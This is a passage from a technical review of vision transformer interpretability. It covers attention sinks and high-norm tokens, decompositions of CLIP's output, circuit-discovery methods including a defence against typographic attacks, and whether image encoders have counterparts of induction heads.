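Background patches could also resemble the class token without the network using them. Suppose attention gives every token the same vector $(4, 3)$, whose first coordinate is evidence for the correct class, and an object patch adds its own local evidence, $(6, 0)$. The class token and the background patches are then $(4, 3)$, and the object patch is $(10, 3)$. The added evidence raises the object patch's class score to 10, compared with 4 for the background, but lowers its cosine similarity to the class token to 0.94, compared with 1 for the background. This would explain how label-trained classifiers can have patches that decode correctly to the object, as Schaffer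 and colleagues found in most of them, while their background patches look most like the class token.

### The price of keeping patches local

If information spreads from object to background through attention, limiting attention should prevent that spread. Shi and colleagues trained a ViT-Small in which some blocks restrict patch attention to small windows.

| Blocks with windows of size 4 | ImageNet accuracy | Point-in-Box |
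|---|---|---|
| none | 72.3% | 50.1 |
| four of them | 71.7% | 52.1 |
| all | 63.9% | 59.8 |

Using windowed attention in every block improved localisation by 9.7 points but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. With windows in only four blocks, accuracy fell by just 0.6 points, so the network doesn't need global attention in every block. Increasing the patch size from 16 to 28 pixels had a similar effect, raising Point-in-Box from 44 to 52 but lowering a Base model's accuracy from 62% to 55%. This comparison is less informative because larger patches also blur detail and shorten the sequence.

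Attention windows stop a patch from reading any patch outside its window. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) describes an adjustable limit, applied during training, on how much information attention can write into each patch's residual stream. Varying this limit produces a range of networks rather than only local or global ones.

The window results agree with Vilas and colleagues' finding that, in a label-trained ViT-B/32, patch tokens get the class label from other patches, not from the class token. Ma and colleagues found that the class token plays a large part in the long vectors of DINOv2. The two findings are compatible because they describe different effects in different networks.

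To keep information local, Shi and colleagues also changed the readout of a Base-size OpenCLIP. For each coordinate of the pooled vector, their method averages only the $K$ patches whose value at that coordinate changes least when a filter smooths the patch's vector.

| Readout during training | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation on VOC (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 55.8% | 10.7 |
| Max pooling | 53.1% | 71.9 |
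| Selective average, $K = 98$ | 56.2% | 75.9 |
| Average of all 196 patches | 55.3% | 13.5 |

Averaging half of the patches for each coordinate, instead of all of them, raised the segmentation score from 13.5 to 75.9 with almost no change in accuracy. The readout made most of the difference among the four networks, which all learned from whole-image captions and had unrestricted attention. These conditions may encourage information to leave the object's patches, but they don't necessarily make the patch tokens useless for locating it.

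### Four explanations, tested on different networks

Position embeddings may also cause the long vectors. When Zhang swapped the position embeddings of corner and central patches in a Base-size DINOv2, the sinks moved and the long vectors moved with them. These vectors form in layer 8, where the MLP raises their norm from 7.8 to 407. Blocking attention at the sink positions in layers 0 to 3 prevented 98% of this growth. Attention in early layers therefore matters here too, but the test doesn't separate what the sinks read from the class token and what they read from other patches.

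Zhang's finding is surprising because Darcet and colleagues saw such long vectors only in larger DINOv2 models, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found none in the Base model. The results may differ because Zhang measured in the middle of the network and the others measured at its output. Ma and colleagues did observe that norms drop sharply in the last block of DINOv2 Large.

| Proposed cause | Networks tested | Quantity measured | Evidence that doesn't fit |
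|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the class token | DINOv2 Large and Giant, OpenCLIP Large | norm of rogue patches | blocking it removes little in OpenCLIP |
| Background as a shortcut | mainly label-trained ViTs, Small and Base | similarity to the class token | registers remove high norms but not the similarity |
| Position embeddings | DINOv2 Base | attention received, norm | in DINOv2 Large, the tokens lie in plain regions anywhere in the image |
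| Spare storage | DINOv2 Giant | what probes can decode | in OpenCLIP Base, a constant key and value work equally well |

Some of these explanations describe different steps of one process. A position embedding or a plain texture could determine which patch is affected. Reading the class token could then push that patch's vector in a direction that an MLP amplifies, and the network could come to depend on the amplified vector as a fixed target for attention. This combination fits DINOv2 best, but nobody has tested all the steps in one model of one size. The original DINO also has a class token, position embeddings and global attention but no high-norm tokens, so these features aren't sufficient to produce them. Darcet and colleagues concluded that model size, length of training and training method all matter, but didn't find out why.

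### Sinks in networks with no class token

SigLIP's patches have no class token to read, so the feedback account can't explain any long vectors they develop. Yet SigLIP had the strongest sinks of all the networks Zhang compared. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found high-norm tokens in Swin and PVT, two families of vision transformer that use average pooling and have no class token. However, those networks process the image at several resolutions, and their high-norm tokens behave differently. In a small PVT, a probe on a high-norm token classified images less accurately than one on an ordinary token.

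Zhang's blocking experiments don't support extending the account so that a sink patch takes the class token's role, though the proof allows it. Blocking attention at the sinks reduced norms by 80% in DINOv2 but raised them by 12.5% in SigLIP.

Position embeddings are a better explanation for SigLIP's high-norm tokens. *Tango* (2026), a study of video language models, found that a few of SigLIP's tokens have exceptionally high norms as soon as the network adds the position embeddings, and that residual connections carry these outliers from layer to layer. Larchenko and colleagues found that the excess norm of the outlying embeddings is mostly in a single coordinate.

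In SigLIP 2 the long vectors develop later. Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026), in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, found them on a few patches of the Base model from block 6 onwards, at positions that vary between images. Of the five longest tokens in the last block, only 3.1% were already among the five longest at block 3, compared with 80% at block 6. An unusually long position embedding therefore can't determine which patches develop them, though an embedding with an unusual direction still might.

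Wyatt and colleagues also tested what these tokens do by keeping only a random 10% of the patches at block 6, running the rest of the network, and recording how often a linear classifier's prediction stayed the same.

| Network and tokens kept in addition to the random 10% | Prediction unchanged |
|---|---|
| DINOv3, class token and registers | 49.4% |
| DINOv3, nothing | 3.9% |
| SigLIP 2, nothing | 8.7% |
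| SigLIP 2, five random patches | 11.7% |
| SigLIP 2, the five longest patches | 36.6% |
| SigLIP 2, an empty register | 8.7% |
| SigLIP 2, a register holding the high-norm activations | 30.9% |

The long patches in SigLIP 2 evidently serve some of the same functions as the class token and registers in DINOv3. Wyatt and colleagues attribute this to global context in the long patches. A constant could have the same effect, as it did in OpenCLIP, and none of their interventions tests this by replacing a long patch with one from another image.

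The sink role isn't tied to particular patches either. When Wyatt and colleagues pruned at block 3, before the usual sinks had formed, a new sink appeared in only 17% of the trials in which they kept the five longest patches. When one appeared, it was among those five in 92% of cases, although few of the five would have become sinks in the intact network.

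## Tracing circuits back from the readout

Swapping and blocking tokens can show which tokens an answer depends on, but not which attention heads and MLPs produced it. To find those components, researchers work backwards from the output. The readout determines where they start and how far back the arithmetic stays simple.

### CLIP's output as a sum

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, started from the fact that CLIP's image vector comes from one token. That token is a sum of layer outputs, and CLIP multiplies it by a matrix $P$ to get a vector that it can compare with captions. Multiplying each term separately gives the same result, so

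$$P z_L^0 = P z_0^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P a_l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P m_l$$

with $a_l$ and $m_l$ again standing for the attention and MLP outputs of block $l$. The attention terms split further, because each is a sum over heads and over the tokens that the class token reads:

$$P a_l = \sum_h \sum_{i=0}^{N} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = A_{0i}^{l,h}\, P\, W^{l,h}\, \text{LN}(z_{l-1}^i)$$

Here $A_{0i}^{l,h}$ is the class token's attention to token $i$ in head $h$ of block $l$, and $W^{l,h}$ is the product of that head's value and output matrices. In ViT-B/16 this gives 12 × 12 × 197 = 28,368 vectors, each of which can be compared with a caption. Summing them over tokens gives one head's contribution to the image vector, and summing them over blocks and heads gives one token position's contribution.

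CLIP also normalises the class token before applying $P$, which isn't a linear step. Gandelsman and colleagues make it linear by fixing the mean and standard deviation at the values computed for that image. The split is exact, but it takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended where it did.

### Late attention layers write the answer

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation to find out which terms matter. They replaced a term in the sum with its average over the ImageNet validation images and measured zero-shot accuracy. The rest of the network still ran on the original vectors, so the test measures only a component's direct effect, meaning what it adds directly to the final class token.

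| OpenCLIP model | Intact | All MLP terms averaged | Class token's attention to itself averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% |

Averaging the attention terms of every block except the last four also made little difference, while averaging those of the last four reduced accuracy drastically. This fits the shuffling experiments, where the class token's influence came late.

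CLIP still depends on its MLPs and early blocks, because they shape the patch vectors that the late heads read. This indirect effect doesn't appear in the sum as a separate term. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, examines part of this effect by describing what single MLP neurons contribute through later attention layers.

Many of the late heads were specialised. For each of the 64 heads in the last four blocks of ViT-L/14, Gandelsman and colleagues searched 3,498 short texts for those that best accounted for the variation in the head's output. One head's top texts described shapes, another's colours, and another's numbers of objects, though not every head had a clear theme. The model still reached 72.77% accuracy when they kept only the part of each head's output that 60 texts could express and replaced everything else with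 its average.

They tested these labels on Waterbirds, a dataset that puts some waterbirds on land backgrounds and some land birds on water. Averaging the contributions of the heads labelled "location" raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on the worst group from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten randomly chosen heads gave at most 57.7% in five tries. ViT-H/14 improved much less, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

### A map that isn't inverted

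Summing the vectors at each token position gives a map of how much each position contributed to the match with a caption. On an ImageNet segmentation benchmark, this map reached 54.5 mIoU, compared with 43.8 for raw attention. This may seem surprising given Schaffer and colleagues' finding that decoded CLIP patches score lower on the object than on the background.

For their map, Schaffer and colleagues applied CLIP's projection to a patch token as if it were the class token, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues used what each patch contributed to the class token after the heads' value and output matrices had transformed it. Gandelsman and colleagues also subtracted the average map over all ImageNet classes, which could reverse an inverted map by itself. In the earlier example, the cat patch scored 0.20 for "cat" and 0.15 for "truck", and the background patch scored 0.25 and 0.24. Subtracting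 each patch's mean leaves "cat" scores of 0.025 for the cat patch and 0.005 for the background patch, so the cat patch now scores higher. Nobody seems to have measured how much each difference contributes to the improvement.

### The same split under average pooling

With average pooling, the output is still a sum, but every patch is now an end point. Leaving out normalisation after the last block,

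$$P\bar z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P z_0^i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,(a_l^i + m_l^i)$$

The first term was a constant in CLIP, but here it contains the embedded pixels. An MLP can also write information about the image directly into the output, without an attention layer first moving it to a class token. So there is less reason to expect direct effects only in late attention layers.

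Each attention term now has two positions, the patch $i$ that reads and the patch $j$ that it reads from. With 196 patches and 144 heads, that makes about 5.5 million vectors instead of 28,368. If we add up over the reading patches, patch $j$ contributes through one head

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{ij}\Big)\, P\, W\, \text{LN}(z^j)$$

The sum in brackets is the total attention that patch $j$ receives, the quantity Zhang used to find attention sinks. A strong sink therefore gets a large weight in this decomposition, but its contribution also depends on the length and direction of its value vector.

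### Where SigLIP's head stops the trace

With the attention weights fixed, the weighted sum $o$ in SigLIP's attention-pooling head can be split into contributions from patches, blocks and heads, much as CLIP's output can. The MLP that follows is nonlinear, so its output can't be split this way.

Suppose one hidden unit of that MLP outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 5, and zero otherwise. Two patches supply 3 and 4, so the unit outputs 2, but either patch alone would produce nothing. There is no single correct way to divide the 2 between them. We could use the gradient at the actual input, which credits the patches with 3 and 4 and leaves −5 unassigned, or remove one patch at a time, which credits each with the full 2.

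Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) automated the decomposition for other encoders in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. Their algorithm works backwards through the network's computation, splitting the output at every linear step and stopping at a nonlinear one. Applied to SigLIP, it should split $o$ into its parts and return the pooling MLP's contribution as a single term. They didn't test SigLIP, so the size of that term is unknown.

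Balasubramanian and colleagues compared six encoders by replacing the direct contributions of more and more layers with their averages, starting from the last layer. In CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy on ImageNet fell to zero once the last few layers were replaced. In DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, it fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers were replaced. These four more robust networks were all trained on ImageNet, so training data separates the two groups. The type of readout does not, since Swin uses average pooling and DeiT has a class token. Balasubramanian and colleagues infer that networks trained on ImageNet store features for ImageNet classification redundantly across layers.

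Labelling components with text is harder outside CLIP, because the other networks have no text encoder. Balasubramanian and colleagues learned a separate linear map from each component into CLIP's space. For DeiT-B/16, only 18.5% of the top-ten labels matched those from the network's own classifier, though this was more than twice the rate with a single shared map.

### From components to connections

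A direct contribution covers only the last step of a computation. If a late head writes "zebra" into the class token, we'd also like to know which earlier components passed it information about the stripes. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) trace such connections with Vi-CD, which adapts a pruning procedure from language models.

In this method, the network is a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Every component reads from the residual stream, so each one connects to every later component and to the final logits. To keep the graph small, all heads in a block share one input node. A model with 12 blocks of 12 heads then has about 2,000 possible connections.

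The method needs two versions of each image. In the clean version $x$ the object is visible, and in the corrupted version $\tilde x$ an image-editing model has painted over it with plausible background. A component $v$ then receives

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x)\,\big]$$

where $r_u$ is the output of component $u$, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Vi-CD begins with all connections in the circuit and tries removing them one at a time. If the logit of the target class changes by less than a threshold, the connection stays out. What remains at the end is the circuit for that class.

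Both versions have the same background, so a connection that carries only background information makes no difference and drops out of the circuit. The circuits therefore describe how a network recognises the object itself and leave out any use the network makes of the background, such as treating water as evidence for a boat.

### How faithful and how sparse

Żukowska and colleagues searched for each circuit on 128 correctly classified images of one class. They call a circuit faithful if the network still classifies such images correctly when only the circuit's connections carry clean information. In a supervised ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections had near-perfect accuracy. The best gradient-based alternative, which estimates the importance of connections instead of testing them one by one, needed about ten times as many connections. Vi-CD also found sparse, faithful circuits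 in OpenCLIP ViT-B/32.

Accuracy on one class is a lenient test, because a circuit that produced "zebra" for every image would pass it. Merging the circuits of two classes provided a stricter test, and the merged circuits could distinguish the two classes without further training. Related classes shared more connections than unrelated ones. For example, the circuit for Pembroke corgis overlapped most with those for other dogs, and the circuit for revolvers overlapped most with those for rifles.

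The circuits varied from run to run. Żukowska and colleagues searched 20 times per class with different samples of images, and measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap was between 0.6 and 0.8. If two circuits have 100 connections each, an overlap of 0.7 means they share about 82. Connections that start at attention heads were the least stable.

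They interpret the variation as redundancy, with several overlapping circuits able to do the same job. The procedure probably adds to the variation. If two heads do the same work, removing either one has little effect, so the procedure may drop whichever it tests first, and that choice affects every later test.

### Circuits for misleading text

CLIP can misclassify a picture because of words written on it. An apple with a paper label reading "iPod" is the best-known example of such a typographic attack. To find the circuit responsible, Żukowska and colleagues reversed the roles of the two versions, so that the image with text was the clean one and the image without it the corrupted one. At each component in the circuit they calculated the average difference $v$ that the text makes, separately for each token position $p$, and subtracted that direction wherever it was present:

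$$h_p' = h_p - \alpha\,\max\!\Big(0, \frac{h_p \cdot v_p}{\lVert v_p\rVert^2}\Big)\, v_p$$

The table shows the results for OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, averaged over attack words.

| Added text | Attack succeeds | Accuracy with text | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
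| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The steering strength $\alpha$ was chosen because it cut attack success by 90%, so the first column was partly fixed in advance. The informative result is that accuracy fell only slightly, except with text along the border. Steering the same number of random connections reduced attack success much less reliably. Steering only the circuit's early layers was enough to lower attack success, so the text's influence must depend on early processing.

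In a second test, the effect was less specific to the chosen circuits. Żukowska and colleagues steered the circuits for three weapon classes to stop CLIP from matching harmless images to captions with danger words inserted. This reduced the rate of such mistakes from 11.7% to about 5%. Steering random connections reduced it to about 9%, around 40% of the improvement from steering the circuits.

Vi-CD separates steering directions by token position, but not connections. A connection from a head in block 3 to the MLP in block 7 covers that link at the class token and all the patches. The only exceptions are connections that end at the logits, which must run through the class token because it is the classifier's only input. In an average-pooled network, these connections would also cover every patch.

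### Replacing the residual stream with features

Heads and MLPs often do several jobs, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses smaller units. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after each layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and replaces each token's vector with the resulting features plus an error term. People inspected and labelled about 6,600 of these features. Features in early layers mostly respond to colours, lines and positions within the image, and those in later layers mostly respond to objects and their parts.

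The replacement model keeps these features as its nodes and connects features in neighbouring layers. It estimates the importance of a connection from feature $u$ to feature $d$ with gradients:

$$I(u \to d) = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \frac{\partial m}{\partial d_j}\,\frac{\partial d_j}{\partial u_i}\,(u_i - u_i')$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the target class minus the average logit, $u_i$ is the feature's activation at token $i$, and $u_i'$ is a typical value for comparison. The search starts with the last-layer features that matter most for the class, then repeatedly picks the features one layer earlier that matter most for those already chosen.

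For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit in the supervised ViT contained features for green in the early layers, round shapes from layer 6, round fruits in layer 8 and Granny Smiths specifically in layer 9. For "freight car", the circuit included a feature for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. Removing one misleading feature like this for each of seven classes improved the network's ability to tell the real object from the misleading cue alone, from 0.854 to 0.904 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

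The circuits scored 94.1% for faithfulness in the supervised ViT, 85.1% in DINOv2 and 82.3% in CLIP. Each score combines results from circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a few features account for. Randomly chosen features scored 27% to 30%.

The double sum over tokens makes the method practical. Calculating it directly, without its separate terms, is about 200 times faster and gives one number per connection instead of tens of thousands. The resulting circuit leaves out token-to-token interactions. According to the paper, including them would make circuits too large to interpret when there are hundreds of patch tokens, and how the class token interacts with the others remains to be studied. The gradients pass through the attention layers, but the circuit doesn't show which head moved which information.

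### Circuits for abstract concepts

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, argue that a network gets from pixels to an idea such as "angry", which has no appearance of its own, through concrete things that stand for the idea, such as fire or a frowning face. They trained transcoders, which replace each MLP with a large set of sparse features, and traced a separate circuit for each of 3,000 icons. In CLIP, adding noise to the features that carried half of the traced flow lowered the probability of the correct concept about sevenfold, while adding noise to matched random features had almost no effect.

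Ding and colleagues traced the most flow through the early and middle layers and little after layer 6, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues found CLIP's direct effects in the last four attention layers. The two results are compatible because Ding and colleagues' nodes are MLP features, which can't include late attention heads, and their measure counts the same credit again at every step back from the readout.

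The method has a more serious gap in how it handles the movement of information between tokens. Ding and colleagues average each feature's activation over the patches, then calculate the strength of a connection from the residual stream alone. They multiply the source feature's activation by a dot product that measures how well what the source writes matches what the target responds to. This calculation leaves out attention, but a "fire" feature on a patch can affect CLIP's output only after attention has moved the information to the class token. The noise experiment shows that the features matter, but it can't confirm the connections drawn between them.

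### What averaging over patches hides

Suppose a "fur" feature has an activation of 19.6 on ten cat patches and 0 on the other 186, for an average of 1. If the network instead spread the evidence evenly, with an activation of 1 on all 196 patches, the average would also be 1. We would expect networks trained with attention pooling and average pooling to differ in this way, but a circuit averaged over patches would look the same for both.

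Effects at different patches can also cancel. If a connection raises the "cat" logit by 5 through the cat patches and lowers it by 5 through the background, its total importance is zero and the search discards it. A circuit without positions also can't include behaviour defined by which patch a head reads, such as an induction head's.

The decomposition of CLIP's output separates token positions but follows only the last step into the class token. Vi-CD and the replacement model trace back to the input without separating positions. Doing both takes a lot of computation. With 197 tokens, Vi-CD would have to test about 400,000 connections at least once each, instead of roughly 2,000. Separating the 38,809 pairs of tokens within each head would add even more.

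Grouping the tokens would take much less computation. Vi-CD's images already come with an outline of the object, so one could treat the class token, the object patches and the background patches as three groups. That would give about 6,000 connections, enough to show whether the evidence goes directly from the object patches to the class token or through the background patches.

### Different images, different paths

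Averaging over images causes a similar problem. Language-model researchers usually study a narrow task with a fixed sentence pattern, but images of a class such as "boat" follow no such pattern. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* warns that images of one class may depend on different pathways, so an average over them may not describe any of them. It compared the circuits of two images from the same class and found few shared features in the early layers and more in the later ones.

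A class circuit that has to work for every image will contain all the common paths, even if each image uses only one. It may still leave out rare paths. In the supervised ViT, Vi-CD's thresholds ranged from about 0.016 to 0.072, depending on the class. If a connection changes the logit by 1 in 5% of the images and has no effect in the rest, its average effect is 0.05, which is below the threshold for some classes, so the connection would be removed from their circuits.

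Ding and colleagues avoid this by tracing each image separately, but their circuits ranged from 16 to 643 features, and one then has to find what the circuits have in common. Żukowska and colleagues found that circuits from different samples of a class became steadily more alike as the samples grew from 8 to 128 images, so at least part of the variation between their runs came from the choice of images.

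## Do vision transformers have counterparts of induction heads?

If a text contains A B and later reaches another A, induction heads make a language model expect B.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers do this together. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token into the next, so B's vector now includes the information that A came before it. In the later layer, the induction head at the second A uses this information to attend to tokens preceded by A. It therefore attends to B and copies its content, which raises the probability of B as the next token. One layer isn't enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and the second A share no information at first.

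We can write this as a small calculation. Suppose each token's vector has a part $c$ for its own content and a part $n$ for the content of the previous token, which the first head fills in. The induction head then computes

$$s_{ij} = c_i \cdot n_j, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, c_j$$

where $s_{ij}$ is token $i$'s score for token $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that follows from it. At the second A, $c_i$ is A. The first B is the only token whose $n_j$ is also A, so it gets the most attention and the head outputs B.

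The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. The head must attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found two heads that do both in GPT-2 small, an early language model, in layers 5 and 6. The strongest previous-token heads are in layers 2 and 4, early enough for the induction heads to use their output.

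To have the same circuit, an image encoder would need heads that read at a fixed offset, heads that match by content, and a way to copy the information these heads read. It would also need a training objective that rewards copying.

### Offset heads in six vision transformers

Vision transformers have the first ingredient of an induction circuit. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared six ViT-B/16 models, trained with class labels, CLIP, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT. (BEiT, like MAE, learns to fill in hidden patches.) They collected each head's attention maps for all patch tokens in 5,000 ImageNet images, shifted each map to centre it on the current patch, and averaged them.

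Some heads attended almost entirely to the current patch, and others to a wider neighbourhood or a stretch of the same row or column. All six models also had offset heads, whose attention peaked at a point or region to one side of the current patch, vertically or horizontally.

Walmer and colleagues argue that vision transformers need offset heads. A convolutional filter has a separate weight for each position it covers, so it can distinguish an eye above a nose from a nose above an eye. A head that attends evenly to the whole neighbourhood can detect that both are nearby, but not how they are arranged. The presence of offset heads under six kinds of training makes the argument plausible, but the attention maps can't establish it because they don't show what happens to a network without those heads.

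An offset head that reads the patch to the left is the closest counterpart of a previous-token head. The two aren't quite equivalent, because a word has one predecessor while an interior patch has eight neighbours. Consecutive patches in the sequence can also be far apart in the image. In a 14 by 14 grid numbered row by row from 1, patches 14 and 15 lie at opposite edges.

To support induction, a head that attends to a neighbouring token must also write that token's content in a form that a later head can match. An attention map can't show whether it does this.

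Averaged attention maps are also unsuitable for finding the induction head, the second half of the circuit. An offset head's map stays sharp after averaging because the head always attends at the same displacement. An induction head's displacement depends on where the matching content lies, so its map would blur when averaged over thousands of photographs.

### Comparing two objects

The best evidence for matching by content comes from Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*. They fine-tuned vision transformers to judge whether two objects in an image were the same. Each object had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and two objects counted as the same only if both shape and colour matched. The objects were aligned with the patch grid, each occupying four patches in a ViT-B/16, so it was clear which tokens belonged to which object.

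A harder version of the task used two pairs of objects. The network had to classify each pair as same or different and then compare the two results. The correct answer was "same" if the results matched, including when both pairs were mismatched. CLIP and DINOv2 models reached at least 97% accuracy on new images in both versions.

In the fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16, object patches attended mostly to other patches of the same object in the first six layers, and this attention peaked at layer 3. Attention to the other object in the pair peaked later, at layer 6 in the simple task and layer 5 in the harder one. In the harder task, attention between the two pairs peaked next. Lepori and colleagues call the early stage perceptual and the later stage relational.

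They then intervened on each stage. For the perceptual stage, they searched for separate parts of the vectors that held shape and colour, and replaced one part with its counterpart from another image. Giving a red square the colour vector of a blue one, for example, could change the answer from "different" to "same" without changing the square's shape. This worked in the first few layers but did no better than chance from layer 5 onwards, which suggests the comparison had already taken place.

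To test the relational stage, they gave both objects the same invented shape or colour vector, one that came from no real object. If the network compares the two vectors, it should judge the objects "same". It did so most reliably when the invented vector was the sum of two real ones, and less reliably when it was an interpolation between two. It rarely did so when they sampled each coordinate separately from a realistic distribution, and it failed for random vectors. The comparison extends beyond objects seen in training, but not to arbitrary content. Language models may be no more flexible in this respect, since the random sequences used to test them consist of familiar tokens in an unfamiliar order.

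In the harder task, the network has to store a judgement about each pair before it can compare the pairs. A linear probe could read this judgement from layer 5 onwards. Adding the direction for "different" to a matching pair's tokens reliably reversed the judgement at layer 5, but not in deeper layers. As in the counting experiments, the information remained readable after the network had stopped using it.

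The two stages don't develop in every network. Neither a DINO model fine-tuned on the harder task nor a ViT trained from scratch on the simple task showed this sequence. The ViT reached only 76.5% accuracy on new images, but an extra loss that pushed its attention through the stages in order raised this to 93.9%. On the harder task, a network trained from scratch stayed at chance unless it had both this loss and another that separated shape from colour. With both, it reached 94.1%.

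These experiments show that a vision transformer can compare the content of distant patches, but they don't show an attention head searching by content. An induction head has to pick the matching token out of many candidates, whereas the images in the simple task contain only one other object, so a head could reach it by attending to anything that isn't background. The stages also come from images in which the two objects match as well as images in which they don't. In these networks, attention might simply bring the two objects' features together, and an MLP might then compare them. Lepori and colleagues leave identifying the heads and MLPs involved to future work.

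The outputs also differ, because a same-different circuit computes whether two objects are the same, whereas an induction head copies the content of the token next to the match.

### Gathering neighbours without a search

A looser counterpart, called a composition circuit, would omit the search. Under this hypothesis, heads in early layers collect features from the patches around a central one, and a later head combines them in the central patch's token. For example, one patch of a grasshopper photograph might contain a green diagonal line and the next a green curve. Once a single token holds both, an MLP could recognise the combination as a grasshopper's head.

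Some mechanism of this kind must exist, since the network starts with edges and colours in separate patches and ends with whole objects. The only evidence for the specific circuit is a set of attention maps from a ViT-B/32. In the early layers, the maps show bands near the diagonal, where patches attend to nearby ones, and from about layer 8 or 9 the attention is much more global. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already measured that shift as a growing attention distance, and many kinds of circuit would produce it.

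The second step may not be necessary. An attention head adds information from the tokens it attends to into the attending token, so the neighbours' features reach the central patch in the first step, and the MLP in the same block can combine them. One could test the hypothesis by removing the early neighbour heads and checking whether later features for object parts disappear, then doing the same with a candidate for the later head.

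A composition circuit would resemble a convolution more than an induction head, because it would always combine the same relative positions, while the position an induction head attends to depends on content.

### Why a classifier has little reason to copy

A causal language model cannot attend to the next token, so copying it from an earlier occurrence of the same phrase can be the only way to predict it. The model is also trained to predict the next token at every position, so each repeated phrase can reinforce induction heads.

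An image classifier has one target per picture and sees the whole picture. If a photograph shows a row of identical windows, an offset head lets a patch on one window attend directly to the patch on its right. Finding another window and copying the patch to its right would add no new information. Matching similar patches could still help the classifier, for instance to recognise a regular pattern, but the classifier wouldn't need to copy the match's neighbour. The same applies to CLIP's image encoder.

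Hiding patches makes copying useful again, because a repeated window elsewhere in the image may be the best evidence for what is missing. Copying would help an autoregressive image model for the same reason, since it predicts each patch from those before it.

Where the copying could happen depends on the model's design. An MAE's encoder receives only the visible patches, and a separate decoder fills in the rest. The copying would therefore probably happen in the decoder, which, as Walmer and colleagues note, is discarded after training. BEiT fills in the hidden patches inside the vision transformer itself. DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 also have losses on hidden patches, so BEiT, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 are better places to look for copying than the original CLIP or a classifier.

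Even in these models, copying from a distant match might help only a little, because a missing patch of sky can be filled in from the patches next to it. Walmer and colleagues found that the last layers of MAE and BEiT still had both local and global heads, whereas the last layers of the other four models had only global ones. This would make sense if much of the filling in relies on nearby patches, though it doesn't rule out a few heads that copy from further away.

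Repeats in photographs are also rarely exact. Lighting and perspective change the pixels, and the patch grid can divide identical objects differently. If windows repeat every 40 pixels and patches are 16 pixels wide, the patch boundaries shift by 8 pixels from one window to the next. A useful visual induction head would have to match patches despite these differences.

Induction heads in language models may offer a precedent for vision transformers. Olsson and colleagues propose that many of these heads complete patterns whose parts resemble earlier ones without matching them exactly. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy one token at a time from heads that copy whole multi-token words. The second kind suggests that induction can work on units larger than a token, which an image encoder would probably need for objects or parts that cover several patches.

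### Matching on either side of a gap

Experiments with text show that induction doesn't require a causal mask. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained two types of small attention-only transformer on the same text. One type had a causal mask and predicted the next token. The other was a masked diffusion model, which has bidirectional attention and learns to restore hidden tokens.

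Suppose a sequence contains X A Y and, elsewhere, X [mask] Y. The usual induction head finds the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, but this doesn't work here because every hidden position starts with the same mask vector. In the masked models, one first-layer head copies the token on the left into each position, and another copies the token on the right. The hidden position and A's position then both hold X and Y as neighbours. Induction heads in the second layer match these neighbours and copy A into the hidden position.

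Catruna and Radoi measured how much a repeated context raised the log probability of the correct token compared with a sequence without repeats. Models with one layer gained almost nothing. With two layers, the average gain was 4.13 nats when the other copy came earlier in the sequence and 4.07 when it came later, which multiplies the token's probability by about 60 in both cases.

Bidirectional attention had an advantage because it could match context on both sides. The masked model's gain was 2.23 nats with only the four nearest neighbours on the left visible and 4.39 nats with four visible on each side, compared with 3.46 nats for the causal model. In the two-layer models analysed, removing either of the two first-layer heads reduced the gain by about 1.6 to 2.5 nats.

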